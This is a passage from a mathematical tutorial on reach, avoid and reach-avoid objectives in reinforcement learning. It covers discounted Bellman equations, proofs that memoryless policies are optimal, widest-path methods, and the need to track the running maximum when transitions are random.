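As γ approaches 1, the bound goes to zero, so V approaches v* in every state. The equation has infinitely many solutions at γ = 1, but the discounted solutions approach the least of them, which is v*.

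### A second proof that an optimal policy exists

The agent needs a good policy more than exact values, and a policy can be optimal even if V is slightly wrong. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two different reward levels. In the chain the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 5, so Δ = 1. If γ is high enough that v*(s) − V(s) < Δ in every state s, then every greedy policy for V attains v*(s) from every state.

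To prove this, we take a state x whose reward r(x) is below v*(x). These are different reward levels, so r(x) ≤ v*(x) − Δ < V(x). The rearranged equation then shows that stopping in x isn't the best option, so V(x) is a weighted average of r(x) and the value of the best successor. Since r(x) is below V(x), the successor's value must be above it.

The greedy agent moves to such a successor, so V rises with every step until the agent reaches a state y whose reward equals the best maximum achievable from y. It must reach such a state because there are finitely many states and it can't visit any of them twice while V is rising.

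We still need to check that the agent hasn't lost access to a better reward on the way. If it started in s, then v*(y) ≥ V(y) ≥ V(s) > v*(s) − Δ. Also, v*(y) ≤ v*(s), because y can be reached from s. Both v*(y) and v*(s) are reward levels, and different levels are at least Δ apart, so v*(y) = v*(s). The agent has therefore received the best reward available from s.

Since there are finitely many states and each has a finite hitting time, the error bound implies that some γ below 1 meets the condition. This proves again, without choosing a plan for each state, that one memoryless policy attains the best maximum from every state. This proof relies more on finiteness than the induction does, because a single γ must work for all states and there must be a smallest gap between reward levels.

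For the chain, the bound guarantees that the greedy policy is optimal if 5(1−γ³) < 1, which means γ above about 0.928. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the greedy policy is already optimal at γ = 0.9.

In general, how high γ must be depends on the rewards. If the reward is 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else, then v* − V is at most 1−γ^τ wherever the goal can be reached. This is always less than the gap of 1, so any γ strictly between 0 and 1 gives an optimal greedy policy, even if the goal is a thousand steps away.

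Finely graded rewards require a discount factor much closer to 1. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 minus its distance from the charger in metres, rounded to the nearest centimetre, so that the gap between neighbouring reward values is 0.01. If the rewards span a range of 10 and the longest route takes 100 steps, the bound requires γ^100 > 0.999, or γ above about 0.99999. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the initial error then takes about 460,000 rounds. The greedy choice also depends on tiny differences. From a state 5 metres short of the best position, the value rises by only about 0.00005 in the next step. A later section discusses what happens when a learned value function has errors larger than that.

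### What a low discount factor costs

If γ is too low, the agent chooses a smaller reward that it can reach sooner over a larger one that takes longer. Suppose it starts in a state with reward 0 and has two options. One leads in a single step to an absorbing state with reward 4. The other leads through two states with reward 0 to an absorbing state with reward 5, three steps from the start. The first option scores 4γ and the second 5γ³, so the agent chooses the second only if γ² > 0.8, that is, if γ exceeds about 0.894. At γ = 0.85 it compares 3.4 with about 3.07 and takes the 4, and because that state is absorbing, it can never reach the 5.

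Discounting therefore limits how much further the agent will go for a better reward. If the rewards along the way are zero, the agent prefers a reward of 5 to a reward of 4 when the 5 is at most 2 steps further away at γ = 0.9, or at most 22 steps further at γ = 0.99. Any such limit is a mistake for an agent scored only by its largest reward, because the objective doesn't penalise arriving later.

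Engineers therefore often raise γ during training, to get a rough answer quickly before refining it. Chen and colleagues raise it from 0.9 to 0.99 when training their baseline, which uses the update of Fisac and colleagues.

### Low reach values and high avoid values

The discounted reach value is never above v*, so if it is positive, the agent can reach the goal. But it can be negative even when the goal is reachable. Subtracting 4 from every reward in the chain, as in the first section, leaves s3 as the only goal and lowers every discounted value by 4. At γ = 0.9 the values from s3 back to s0 are then 1, 0.6, 0.34 and −0.094. V(s0) is negative, although the agent can reach the goal from s0 in three steps.

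For the avoid objective, the discounted equation is

W(s) = (1−γ) q(s) + γ min{ q(s), max_a W(f(s,a)) },

and its solution is never below the true avoid value w*. To see why, substitute w* into the right-hand side. The minimum equals w*(s), by the undiscounted equation, so the result is (1−γ) q(s) + γ w*(s). This is at least w*(s), because q(s) ≥ w*(s). The update preserves order, so repeating it can only raise the values further, and they converge to W.

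Here the error is dangerous. Suppose a car heads for a wall at one metre per step and can neither brake nor turn. Let q be its distance from the wall in metres, and −1 once it has crashed. The true avoid value is −1 in every state. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are:

| Steps until the crash | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| True avoid value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
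| Discounted avoid value | 0.249 | −0.168 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |

Four steps before an unavoidable crash, the discounted value is positive, so a monitor relying on its sign would classify the car as safe. Raising γ to 0.99 only moves this error earlier. Counting back from the crash, the sign is first wrong at 14 steps.

The error W(s) − w*(s) is at most (1−γ^N)(q_max − w*(s)), where q_max is the largest q and N is the longest time for which the agent can keep q above w*(s). This mirrors the reach bound, but the exponent is the longest time the agent can put off its worst moment rather than the shortest time to success. The error is therefore potentially greatest where trouble is inevitable but distant, which is where early warnings are most valuable.

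Hsu and colleagues emphasise this difference when they extend the discounted update to reach-avoid tasks, where the agent must reach a goal without entering a hazard on the way. They prove that their discounted value never overestimates the set of states from which the agent can succeed, and note that the safety-only version lacks this guarantee.

### Discounting without changing the sign

Gottipati and colleagues, whose gold-mine experiment appeared in the first section, discount in another way. They score a trajectory by the largest value of γ^t r_t, so a reward loses a fixed proportion of its size for every step it takes to reach. In a deterministic world with rewards on states, the equation is

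V(s) = max{ r(s), γ max_a V(f(s,a)) }.

They prove that the update is a contraction with factor γ and that a greedy policy is optimal for the discounted score. In the chain at γ = 0.9, the values from s3 back to s0 are 5, 4.5, 4.05 and 3.645. Rewards along the way affect the score only if one of them is the largest after discounting. Otherwise, among routes to the same positive reward, the shortest scores highest.

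Multiplying a reward by γ^t doesn't change its sign. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards −4, −2, −3 and 1, the values from s3 back to s0 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so all four states correctly have a positive value. The update of Fisac and colleagues gave s0 a negative value.

The discounted form has a problem when no reachable reward is positive. Subtracting 6 from the chain's original rewards gives −6, −4, −5 and −1. An agent that stays in s3 then has discounted rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on, which rise towards 0. Their least upper bound is 0, though none of them equals it, and the equation gives V = 0 in all four states. The states are tied again, so the values no longer show that s3 is the best place to be. Unlike the weighted average, this form depends on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale.

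*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) builds on this property of the sign. It uses the same score as Gottipati and colleagues, but in continuous time and with the sign reversed. A cost g is negative in the target and zero or positive outside it, and the controller minimises the smallest value of e^(−λt) g over time, where λ is a discount rate. An update that looks ahead by σ seconds has the discount factor γ = e^(−λσ). The new result is that the Bellman equation for this score has a unique solution, which also solves the partial differential equation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

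Along a trajectory that never reaches the target, the cost g is never negative and, by assumption, is bounded. The factor e^(−λt) shrinks to zero, so the discounted cost does too. Over an infinite horizon, a state from which the target can't be reached therefore has a value of exactly 0, however close its best trajectory comes to the target. States that can reach the target have negative values.

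The test for reachability must therefore be strict. El-Hajj and colleagues prove a proposition that correctly counts the states whose value is below 0, but an earlier passage counts those whose value is at or below 0. Over an infinite horizon, every state satisfies the second condition, because waiting can always bring the discounted cost as close to 0 as desired. Over a finite horizon, a trajectory that stays clear of the target has a positive smallest cost, so the two tests disagree only about trajectories that touch g = 0 without going below it.

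Even the strict test can be hard to apply to computed values. In the paper's first experiment, the controller accelerates a point along a line to bring it near a chosen position and speed. With the reported constants, g has its minimum, about −0.025, at the centre of the target. The discount rate is 1 per second, so a state at least 5 seconds from the target has a value between −0.00017 and 0. A neural network would need errors smaller than that to distinguish this state from one that can never reach the target. In this experiment the point can reach the target from every state, so there is no boundary between the two kinds of state.

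The second experiment does have a boundary between safe and unsafe states. A car with constant speed and a limited turning rate has to stay out of a circular region, and the learned boundary closely matched one computed without discounting. By the argument above, the exact value of every safe state in this problem is also 0, so the value does not show how large a safe car's margin is. The weighted average of Fisac and colleagues keeps some information about the margin, but it can have the wrong sign.

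### Separating speed from accuracy

In all these versions, lowering γ makes the updates converge faster but the result less accurate. For a fixed policy, Chen and colleagues use two numbers, rather than γ alone, to control speed and accuracy.

Their update draws a random number of steps n and takes the largest safety signal that the robot produced over those steps. With probability δ^n, where δ < 1, it also includes the current estimate for the final state in the maximum. Otherwise it replaces that estimate with a number too low to affect the maximum. A second parameter, λ (unrelated to the discount rate above), controls n, which averages 1/(1−λ).

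A difference between two estimates affects the result only when the update uses the estimate, so each round multiplies the distance between them by at most the average of δ^n, which is (1−λ)δ/(1−λδ). This factor is about 0.16 with λ = 0.99, the main setting in the experiments, and δ = 0.95, one of the values tested. At that rate, 3 rounds are guaranteed to shrink an error at least a hundredfold, compared with 459 for the update of Fisac and colleagues at γ = 0.99. Raising λ towards 1 makes the value more accurate and, for a fixed δ, speeds up convergence.

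The method needs more data for each update, since a typical stretch at λ = 0.99 is 100 steps long and the robot must already have walked all of it. With δ = 0.95, the update almost never uses the estimate at the end of such a stretch, so it can miss a later fall. The method therefore still overestimates the robot's safety, as the discounted avoid value does, until λ is close enough to 1 for the stretches to include the fall.

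## Does the proof survive when hazards must be avoided on the way?

Adding hazards breaks the induction on hitting time. The theorem that one memoryless policy is best from every state still holds, but its proof has to go through the states in order of value instead of hitting time.

### The reach-avoid value

With r and q as before (q is positive outside the hazard), the reach-avoid score of a trajectory is

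max over t ≥ 0 of min{ r(s_t), min over κ ≤ t of q(s_κ) }.

The score is the largest reward after capping each one at the smallest q so far. Suppose an agent receives rewards of 0, 2, 1 and 5 while q is 4, 3, −1 and 6. The capped rewards are 0, 2, −1 and −1, so the score is 2. The reward of 5 counts only as −1 because the agent passed through a hazard, where q was −1, to reach it.

In this section, v(s) denotes the reach-avoid value, which is the best score that any sequence of actions can obtain from s. It is positive exactly when the agent can reach the goal without being in the hazard before or on arrival. The version used by So and colleagues ignores q at the moment of arrival, but the two agree if we replace r by min{r, q}.

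If q is larger than every reward, the cap has no effect and v is the ordinary reach value. The avoid objective is not a special case in the same way, as Hirsch and colleagues point out for tasks with a final time.

To get a Bellman equation, we again split a run after its first state. If the agent counts the reward in s, it scores min{r(s), q(s)}. If it counts a later one, it scores whatever the rest of the run is worth, capped at q(s). The cap applies either way, so

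v(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max_a v(f(s,a)) } }.

Hsu and colleagues derive this equation with the signs reversed. It is the reach equation with a cap, and like the reach equation it has more than one solution, the least of which is v. The greatest solution is the value of an easier task, in which the agent may reach the goal safely or stay out of the hazard for ever. An agent relying on that solution might avoid the hazard but never reach the goal.

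### Why the hitting time can go up

Let s be a state with q = 1 whose only move leads to s′. From s′, the agent can step to a near goal with a reward of 1, or take three steps, through c and d, to a far goal with a reward of 5. Both goals are absorbing. All other rewards are 0, and q is 10 in every state except s.

From s′, the best score is 5, which takes three steps to reach. From s, no plan can score more than 1, because q(s) caps everything that follows. The near goal, two steps away, is enough for that score. If the optimal hitting time now means the fewest steps in which the agent can secure v, it is 2 in s but 3 in s′.

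The earlier proof relied on the value staying the same after each move, so that the hitting time fell by one. Here the value rises from 1 in s to 5 in s′, because the cap in s does not apply in s′. The induction would prove the claim for s only if s′ had a hitting time of at most 1, but its hitting time is greater than 1.

The policy is also no longer guaranteed to be as fast as possible from every state. A memoryless policy that is optimal from s′ must head for the far goal there, so an agent starting in s takes four steps to get a score it could have had in two. In an example from So and colleagues, one policy likewise secures the best score in two steps, while a memoryless one takes four and ends at a higher reward that doesn't improve its score. The faster policy has to remember either the time left or the smallest q so far. In our example, an agent in s′ that remembers meeting q = 1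 can go straight to the near goal.

### Settling states from the highest value down

Sharpless and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing the policy in rounds. Each round settles some states, which means fixing their value and action for good. Let S_n be the set of states settled after n rounds, so that S_0 is empty. In the next round, each unsettled state x has the provisional value

min{ q(x), max{ r(x), highest value among the settled successors of x } }.

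If x has no settled successor, its provisional value is min{q(x), r(x)}. The level α_(n+1) is the largest provisional value of any unsettled state. All unsettled states with this provisional value join the settled set, and α_(n+1) becomes their value. If such a state already has settled successors, π moves to the best of them. Otherwise π may take any action there.

Every round settles at least one state, so the process ends. The levels never rise from one round to the next, because settling a state with value α_(n+1) can't raise another state's provisional value above α_(n+1).

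The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose that after n rounds the settled values are correct and at least α_n, that π attains them, and that no unsettled state has a true value above α_n. This holds trivially before the first round, with α_0 set to infinity. Three claims extend it to round n + 1.

1. *An unsettled state with a settled successor joins next if its own q is high enough.* Let x be such a state, with q(x) ≥ α_(n+1). Its settled successor has a value of at least α_n, which is at least α_(n+1). The provisional value of x is therefore at least α_(n+1). It can't be larger, because α_(n+1) is the largest, so x joins.
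2. *If a state with a settled successor joins, its true value is α_(n+1) and π attains it.* From x, π moves to the best settled successor, and π is already known to be optimal from there. No unsettled successor is better, since unsettled states are worth at most α_n and settled ones at least α_n. The provisional value was therefore based on the best successor of all, and by the Bellman equation it is the true value.
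3. *No state outside S_n is worth more than α_(n+1).* Suppose x were. Then some route from x would end at a reward above α_(n+1), with q above α_(n+1) all the way. Its last state must be settled, because otherwise that state's provisional value would exceed α_(n+1). The route therefore crosses into the settled set at some point. Let z be the last state before it crosses. Since q(z) is above α_(n+1), z joins in this round by claim 1, and its true value is α_(n+1) by claim 2. But the rest of the route scores more than α_(n+1) from z, which is a contradiction.

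The remaining states join without a settled successor. In such a state, the agent immediately obtains the provisional value min{r, q}, and by claim 3 it can't do better. This completes the induction.

The round in which a state joins now replaces the hitting time in the proof. Until the agent receives the reward it needs, each move takes it to a state that joined in an earlier round, so it can't loop. π can choose any settled successor, not just the best one, because every settled successor is worth at least α_n and the value of x can't exceed α_(n+1).

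### The rounds in the example

To include an actual hazard, we add a state h with q = −1 and a reward of 0. It gives the agent a shortcut, since s′ leads to h and h leads to the far goal. The construction then takes six rounds:

| Round | Level α | States that join | Move under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | far goal | none (absorbing) |
| 2 | 5 | d | to the far goal |
| 3 | 5 | c | to d |
| 4 | 5 | s′ | to c |
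| 5 | 1 | s, near goal | s to s′; near goal absorbing |
| 6 | −1 | h | to the far goal |

Although h is next to the far goal, it is settled last. Its provisional value is −1 in every round, because its own q caps the value of whatever lies beyond it. From s′, the shortcut through h would take two steps and the corridor takes three, but s′ is settled after the corridor and before h.

In round 5, the near goal joins because its reward is 1, and s joins because it has a successor worth 5 and a cap of 1. An agent that starts in s goes through s′, c and d to the far goal and scores 1, the best possible score from s.

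### Paths with the strongest weakest link

The construction closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network. Dijkstra's algorithm fixes the distance to each place, nearest first, and these distances are final because extending a route can't make it shorter. Here the states join from highest value to lowest, and extending a route backwards through another state can't raise its smallest q.

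A variant of Dijkstra's algorithm solves the widest path problem, the routing task from the first section in which a path is only as wide as its narrowest link. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020) uses the version of the problem where the goal is to find the widest path from every place to one destination.

For a finite, deterministic world, we can turn the reach-avoid problem into a widest-path problem. We give every move out of a state x the capacity q(x), then add a destination and link every state x to it with capacity min{r(x), q(x)}. Taking this link means stopping in x and keeping the reward. The width of a path to the destination is the smallest q along the way or the final reward, whichever is lower. The widest path from s therefore has width v(s).

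The methods for widest paths then apply directly if the transition function is known. The Dijkstra version takes time proportional to m + n log n, where m is the number of links and n the number of places. *Single-Source Bottleneck Path Algorithm Faster than Sorting for Sparse Graphs* (Duan, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) gives a randomised algorithm that takes time proportional to m√(log n), which is faster when the network has few links per place, as it does for a robot with few actions in each state.

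### Where counting steps still works

Rounds 1 to 4 in the table all have level 5. They settle the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps from the far goal along the corridor. Within a level, the construction is still a backward breadth-first search. If q never limits the score, the whole construction reduces to the earlier search for the reach objective.

In general, the steps within a level lead either to a sufficient reward or to a state with a higher value. In the example, s joins in the first round of level 1 because it leads directly to s′, which is worth 5. If another state with q = 10 led only to s, that state would join one round later.

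This suggests a way to repair the original proof. For each state x, let π(x) be the first action of a plan that secures v(x) in the fewest steps, as before. If the plan has steps left after that action, the next state y is worth at least v(x), because the rest of the plan secures at least v(x) from there. If y is worth exactly v(x), its hitting time is lower than that of x. If y is worth more, its hitting time may be higher, as it is for s′, but the agent has reached a higher value level.

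An agent following π can therefore take only finitely many steps on one level before it either moves up or secures the value of its current state. It can move up only finitely often, because there are finitely many levels. The value it finally secures is at least v(x), because every state it passed through had a q at least as large as that state's own value, so q never fell below v(x) on the way. The policy from the original proof is therefore still optimal, even though the induction on hitting time alone fails.

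This version of the argument requires r and q to take finitely many values, as So and colleagues assume, but it allows infinitely many states. The construction in rounds works only with finitely many states. If infinitely many states lay at ever greater distances from the far goal, every round would add states at level 5 and s would never be added.

As under the reach objective, the agent doesn't need memory to recover from a bad start. Suppose it arrives in a state x having already secured a score of b, and the smallest q it has met so far is m. The best final score it can still get is the larger of b and min{m, v(x)}, and π attains it.

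### What happens after arrival

The reach-avoid value does not depend on anything that happens after the agent receives the reward that counts. Suppose the far goal led only to an absorbing state inside the hazard, instead of being absorbing itself. The values and moves of all the other states would stay the same, because the far goal's own r and q are enough for it to join in round 1. An agent starting in s′ would still choose the far goal, score 5 and then crash, although it could have gone to the near goal and stayed safe for ever with a score of 1.

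Sharpless and colleagues observed this behaviour in a small grid world. The agent drifts upwards at a constant rate and can only go straight or steer left or right, so it can't stop at the target. When trained on the reach-avoid objective, it avoided the obstacle on the way to the target but could end up where a later collision was inevitable.

Designers sometimes want to ignore what happens after the target is reached. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a position where crossing traffic can see it. After that, the intersection no longer counts as a hazard, and the car should drive in. But an aircraft that has to reach a patch of airspace and not crash afterwards needs a different objective, called reach-always-avoid.

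## What changes when transitions are random or chosen by an opponent?

In the previous sections, an action in a given state always led to the same next state. But a robot may slip on a wet floor, and other drivers react to what a car does. To model chance, we let action a in state s lead to each state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Later, we let an opponent choose s′ instead. We still assume finitely many states and actions.

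When transitions are random, the max-over-time objective can mean two different things. An agent can maximise the probability of ever receiving a reward of at least some threshold c, or it can maximise the expected maximum, the average of its largest reward over many runs. In a deterministic world one policy does both, because a policy that attains v*(s) also reaches every threshold that any policy could reach from s.

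If the reward levels are ρ_0 < ρ_1 < … < ρ_k, the two objectives are related by

expected maximum = ρ_0 + (ρ_1 − ρ_0) Pr(max ≥ ρ_1) + … + (ρ_k − ρ_(k−1)) Pr(max ≥ ρ_k).

The expected maximum is a weighted sum of the chances of passing each threshold. It is harder to maximise because the best policy for one threshold may be a poor one for another.

### The probability of reaching a target

We fix a threshold c and call the states with r(s) ≥ c the target. Let p*(s) be the least upper bound, over all policies, of the probability of ever reaching the target from s. These policies may use memory and may choose actions at random. What happens after arrival doesn't matter, so we make the target states absorbing. Then p* is 1 in the target, and everywhere else

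p*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) p*(s′).

We call a state hopeless if p*(s) = 0.

One memoryless policy reaches the target with probability p*(s) from every state s. Varonka and Watanabe, in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, cite this as a textbook result. The hitting-time proof needs some changes to cover it, as a small example shows. The agent has three options in state x and one in state y:

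| State and action | Where it leads | Best chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x, wait | x | 0.8 |
| x, rush | target (0.3) or pit (0.7) | 0.3 |
| x, detour | y | 0.8 |
| y, only action | target (0.4), x (0.5) or pit (0.1) | 0.8 |

An agent that always takes the detour succeeds with a probability p that satisfies p = 0.4 + 0.5p, so p = 0.8. Waiting preserves this probability, but an agent that always waits never arrives. Rushing is the shortest path to the target, at one step, but reduces the chance of success to 0.3. A good policy has to preserve the probability of success and also make progress towards the target.

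Varonka and Watanabe call an action tight if the average of p* over the possible next states equals p*(s), and leaking if that average is lower.

1. *From every state that isn't hopeless, tight actions can lead to the target.* Suppose they can't from some s with p*(s) > 0. Let R be the set of states that the agent can get to from s with tight actions. Let b be the highest value of p* in R, and let B be the set of states in R with this value. A tight action in B leads only to states in R, where p* is at most b. The average over these states is b, so p* must equal b in all of them. Tight actions therefore never leave B. Every leaking action in B lowers the average to b − ε or less, for some fixed ε > 0, because there are finitely many actions. An agent that starts in B and never takes a leaking action stays in B, which contains no target state. Once it takes one, its chance of success is at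 most b − ε. No policy can then come close to b, which contradicts the definition of p*.
2. *The policy.* Let d(s) be the fewest steps in which tight actions can lead from s to the target if chance always favours the agent. Let π(s) be the first action on such a path. It is tight, and with positive probability the next state has a d one lower. In hopeless states, π may take any action.
3. *The agent reaches the target or a hopeless state with probability 1.* Let n be the number of states and δ the smallest positive transition probability. From any other state, the agent has a chance of at least δ^n of reaching the target within n steps. The probability that the outcome is still open after kn steps is therefore at most (1 − δ^n)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.
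4. *The agent succeeds with probability p\*(s).* Since π uses tight actions, the average of p*(s_t) over all runs stays at p*(s_0) for every t. After a long time, nearly every run is either in the target, where p* is 1, or in a hopeless state, where it is 0. The average is then the share of runs that have reached the target, so this share approaches p*(s_0).

In this proof, d takes the place of the hitting time, but d can increase. In the example, d is 2 in x and 1 in y, and half of all attempts from y send the agent back to x. No fixed number of steps is certain to be enough, so the proof cannot use induction on the number of steps remaining. Step 3 relies on repeated attempts instead. After ten attempts from y, fewer than one run in a thousand is still undecided.

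Computing the values also becomes harder. In a deterministic world, repeated updates from below give exact values within n − 1 rounds. Here, starting from 0 outside the target, the estimates for y are 0.4, 0.55, 0.6, 0.675 and so on, approaching 0.8 but never reaching it. Varonka and Watanabe explain that if the estimates start at or below p*, a state gets its exact value in the next round only if one of its tight actions leads exclusively to states with exact values. In the example, x and y each need the other to have its exact value first, so neither ever gets one. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, gives the exact values in polynomial time.

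Reach-avoid tasks need no new proof if entering the hazard ends the run in failure, because we can make the hazard states impossible to leave and then apply the theorem.

For pure avoidance, the agent minimises the probability of ever entering the hazard. Every greedy policy is optimal, as in the deterministic case. Let h*(s) be the lowest achievable probability from state s. Under a fixed policy, the probability of entering the hazard is the least non-negative solution of that policy's equation. If the policy is greedy, h* also solves this equation, so the policy's probability of entering the hazard is at most h*.

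### A gamble that depends on the past

A memoryless policy may no longer be enough to maximise the expected largest reward. Suppose state s has a reward of 1 and leads to state m, which has a reward of 0. In m, the agent can move to an absorbing state with a reward of 1.2, or it can gamble and move with equal probability to an absorbing state with a reward of 2 or one with a reward of 0.

| Start | Expected maximum if it takes 1.2 | Expected maximum if it gambles |
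|---|---|---|
| m | 1.2 | 1 |
| s | 1.2 | 1.5 |

An agent that starts in m should take the reward of 1.2. An agent that arrives from s has already received a reward of 1, so if it loses the gamble its maximum is 1 instead of 0. Its expected maximum from gambling is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so it should gamble. No memoryless policy, even a randomised one, is best from both starting states.

Memory can also matter when there is only one starting state. Suppose the agent begins in a state with a reward of 0 that leads to s or directly to m with equal probability. Always taking the 1.2 gives an expected maximum of 1.2, and always gambling gives 1.25. An agent that remembers whether it passed through s gets 1.35.

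If the agent arrives in m with a running maximum of M between 0 and 2, gambling gives an average of 1 + M/2 and the safe option gives the larger of M and 1.2. The agent should therefore gamble if M is between 0.4 and 2. An earlier section showed that the agent can ignore M in a deterministic world, but it can't when transitions are random, because M raises only the bad outcomes of a gamble and so can change which action has the higher average.

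### What the memoryless recursion computes

The obvious way to adapt the reach equation is to average over the next state:

V(s) = max{ r(s), max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }.

In the example, the recursion gives V(m) = 1.2 and V(s) = max{1, 1.2} = 1.2, but the true value of s is 1.5. Its greedy policy also takes the wrong action after s.

The recursion can only underestimate the expected maximum, because the larger of r(s) and the average later value is never more than the average of the larger of r(s) and each later value. The size of the error can differ between policies. In an example from Veviurko and colleagues, the agent receives 6 and then chooses between two gambles at even odds, one on 12 or 0 and the other on 9 or 7. The true expected maxima are 9 and 8, but the recursion gives 6 and 8, so it ranks the worse gamble higher.

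The recursion is exact if every reward is 0 or 1. If r(s) = 1, the maximum is 1 regardless of later rewards, and if r(s) = 0, it equals the maximum of the later rewards. Taking the maximum before or after averaging therefore gives the same result. The expected maximum is the probability of reaching a reward of 1, which is why a single threshold requires no memory. The recursion is no longer exact when the agent holds a reward that is better than some possible futures and worse than others.

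Tang and colleagues write that Quah and Quek's 2006 method wrongly interchanged the average and the maximum, so it in effect maximised the largest expected reward. Gottipati and colleagues tried to correct this by defining the value of an action as the expected discounted maximum. But in deriving their equation, they replace the rest of the run with its average before comparing it with the current reward, which is valid only if nothing after the next state is random. They prove that the update converges and that the greedy policy is optimal, but these proofs apply to the solution of their equation, which may not be the expected maximum when transitions are random.

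Gottipati and colleagues also write the recursion in two ways, one averaging over the next state after taking the maximum and the other averaging before. For the gamble, both give 1.2 in s. If s offered the gamble directly, without m in between, averaging after the maximum would correctly give 1.5, while averaging before it would still give 1.2. Averaging after the maximum therefore handles one random step correctly, but not randomness further ahead.

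Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, identified the problem for a whole class of objectives. They replace the sum in the usual Bellman update by a general operation g:

Q(s,a) ← g( r, γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ),

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses g(x,y) = x + y, and the max-over-time objective uses g(x,y) = max{x, y}. They prove two theorems:

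- If |g(x,y) − g(x,z)| ≤ |y − z| for all x, y and z, the updates converge to a unique solution from any starting estimates, with or without chance.
- If g also never decreases when its second argument increases, and both rewards and transitions are deterministic, the greedy policy is optimal.

The maximum and the minimum meet both conditions on g. The second theorem excludes random transitions because the solution is the expected score only if g commutes with averaging. Addition commutes with averaging, since the average of r + Y is r plus the average of Y, but the maximum and the minimum do not. Updates that use the maximum or the minimum will therefore converge in a random environment, but possibly to the wrong answer.

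Nägele and colleagues illustrate this with an example where the goal is to maximise the expected smallest reward. The first reward is 1 or −1 at even odds. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. It should gamble after a 1 and take the 0 after a −1, for an expected minimum of −0.15. They report −0.5 for Cui and Yu's method, but the values they list imply that the end of the run counts as a reward of 0, which makes the gamble look worse than it is. Without this extra 0, the method would always gamble and score −0.2, so its lack of memory accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.35 gap.

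### Adding the running maximum to the state

Whether to gamble in m depends on the past only through the running maximum M. If we treat each pair (s, M) as a state, one policy can take the reward of 1.2 in (m, 0) and gamble in (m, 1). The number of pairs is finite because M is always one of the reward levels.

Such a policy also exists in general, by nearly the same proof as for reaching a target. Let u*(s, M) be the least upper bound on the expected final maximum from s with running maximum M. We call a pair (s, M) finished if u*(s, M) = M, meaning the agent can't expect to improve on M. From an unfinished pair, it must be possible to increase M using only actions that preserve u*. Otherwise, as in step 1, an agent that used only those actions would end with M, which is less than u*, and any other action would lower u* by at least a fixed amount.

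The policy takes an action that preserves u* in expectation and begins a shortest possible path to the next increase in the running maximum M. Since M can increase only finitely often, the agent reaches a finished pair with probability 1. The expected value of u* never changes, so the expected final maximum equals u* at the start. The policy therefore attains the best expected maximum, and the agent needs to remember only M.

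Once the state includes M, we can use the construction from the first section, which turns the maximum into an ordinary sum by rewarding only increases in M. A move to s′ gives a reward of max{0, r(s′) − M}. For an agent that arrives in m from s, the safe option now gives 0.2 and the gamble gives 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5. Adding back the initial reward of 1 gives the correct values, 1.2 and 1.5.

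Nägele and colleagues prove that, for any policy on the extended states, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected score under the original objective. Convergence guarantees for standard algorithms therefore carry over, even when transitions are random.

Veviurko and colleagues had already added the running maximum to the state, but they kept the original rewards and changed the Bellman equation. They discount a reward received at time t by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. To compare an old reward with later ones, they divide the stored maximum by γ at every step. With γ = 0.9, a stored maximum of 6 becomes about 6.67 one step later, and only a reward above that would improve the score. They prove that the resulting update is a contraction. They assume that rewards are non-negative, so the stored maximum can start at 0.

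Nägele and colleagues describe the two methods as effectively equivalent for the maximum. That is true without discounting, but with discounting the methods can favour different routes. Suppose route A gives a reward of 4 at time 1 and 5 at time 3, while route B gives only a 5 at time 2. Both have a maximum of 5. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of the increases is 3.6 + 0.729 = 4.329 for A and 4.05 for B. The largest discounted reward is 3.645 for A and 4.05 for B. An agent trained on discounted increases therefore prefers A, because it is also rewarded for improving early, while an agent trained on the largest discounted reward prefers B.

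### Other ways of combining rewards

The same repair works for many other objectives. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives three conditions that together produce a Bellman equation. The state must contain what the agent needs to predict the future, the score must be computable from the current reward and the score of the rest of the run, and the method of handling uncertainty must be compatible with both. The expected maximum meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because averaging is not compatible with taking a maximum. When a condition fails, according to the paper, adding information to the state can often restore the equation.

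How much information about past rewards to store depends on the objective. For the mean reward, Nägele and colleagues store the sum so far and the number of steps. For the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average gains with their variability, they store the mean, the mean square and the number of steps. Storing every past reward works for any objective, but the state then grows with the length of the run.

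Even a sum of rewards can require memory if its value to the agent isn't proportional to its size, for example if a second delivery is worth less than the first. Peng, Tian and Fain study such nonlinear functions of accumulated rewards, which may be of several kinds. Their Bellman equation includes both the time and the rewards accumulated so far.

An algorithm can keep more information about the future instead of remembering the past. Tang and colleagues describe a recursion for the whole probability distribution of the score instead of its average. If the agent gambles in m, the score from there is 2 or 0 with equal probability. At s, the recursion raises every outcome below 1 to 1, so the score is 2 or 1 with equal probability, which gives the correct average of 1.5.

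This evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do in m. If the algorithm keeps only the option with the better average in m, it keeps the 1.2 and discards the gamble, so it can't use the gamble when it computes the value of s. Tang and colleagues point out the mismatch between averaging before and after combining rewards, but leave a full treatment to future work.

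### Forcing a win against an opponent

Now suppose that in state s the agent picks an action a, an opponent sees it and picks a reply d, and the next state is f(s,a,d). The agent's goal is to reach a target whatever the opponent does. This is a finite reachability game, and induction on time works again.

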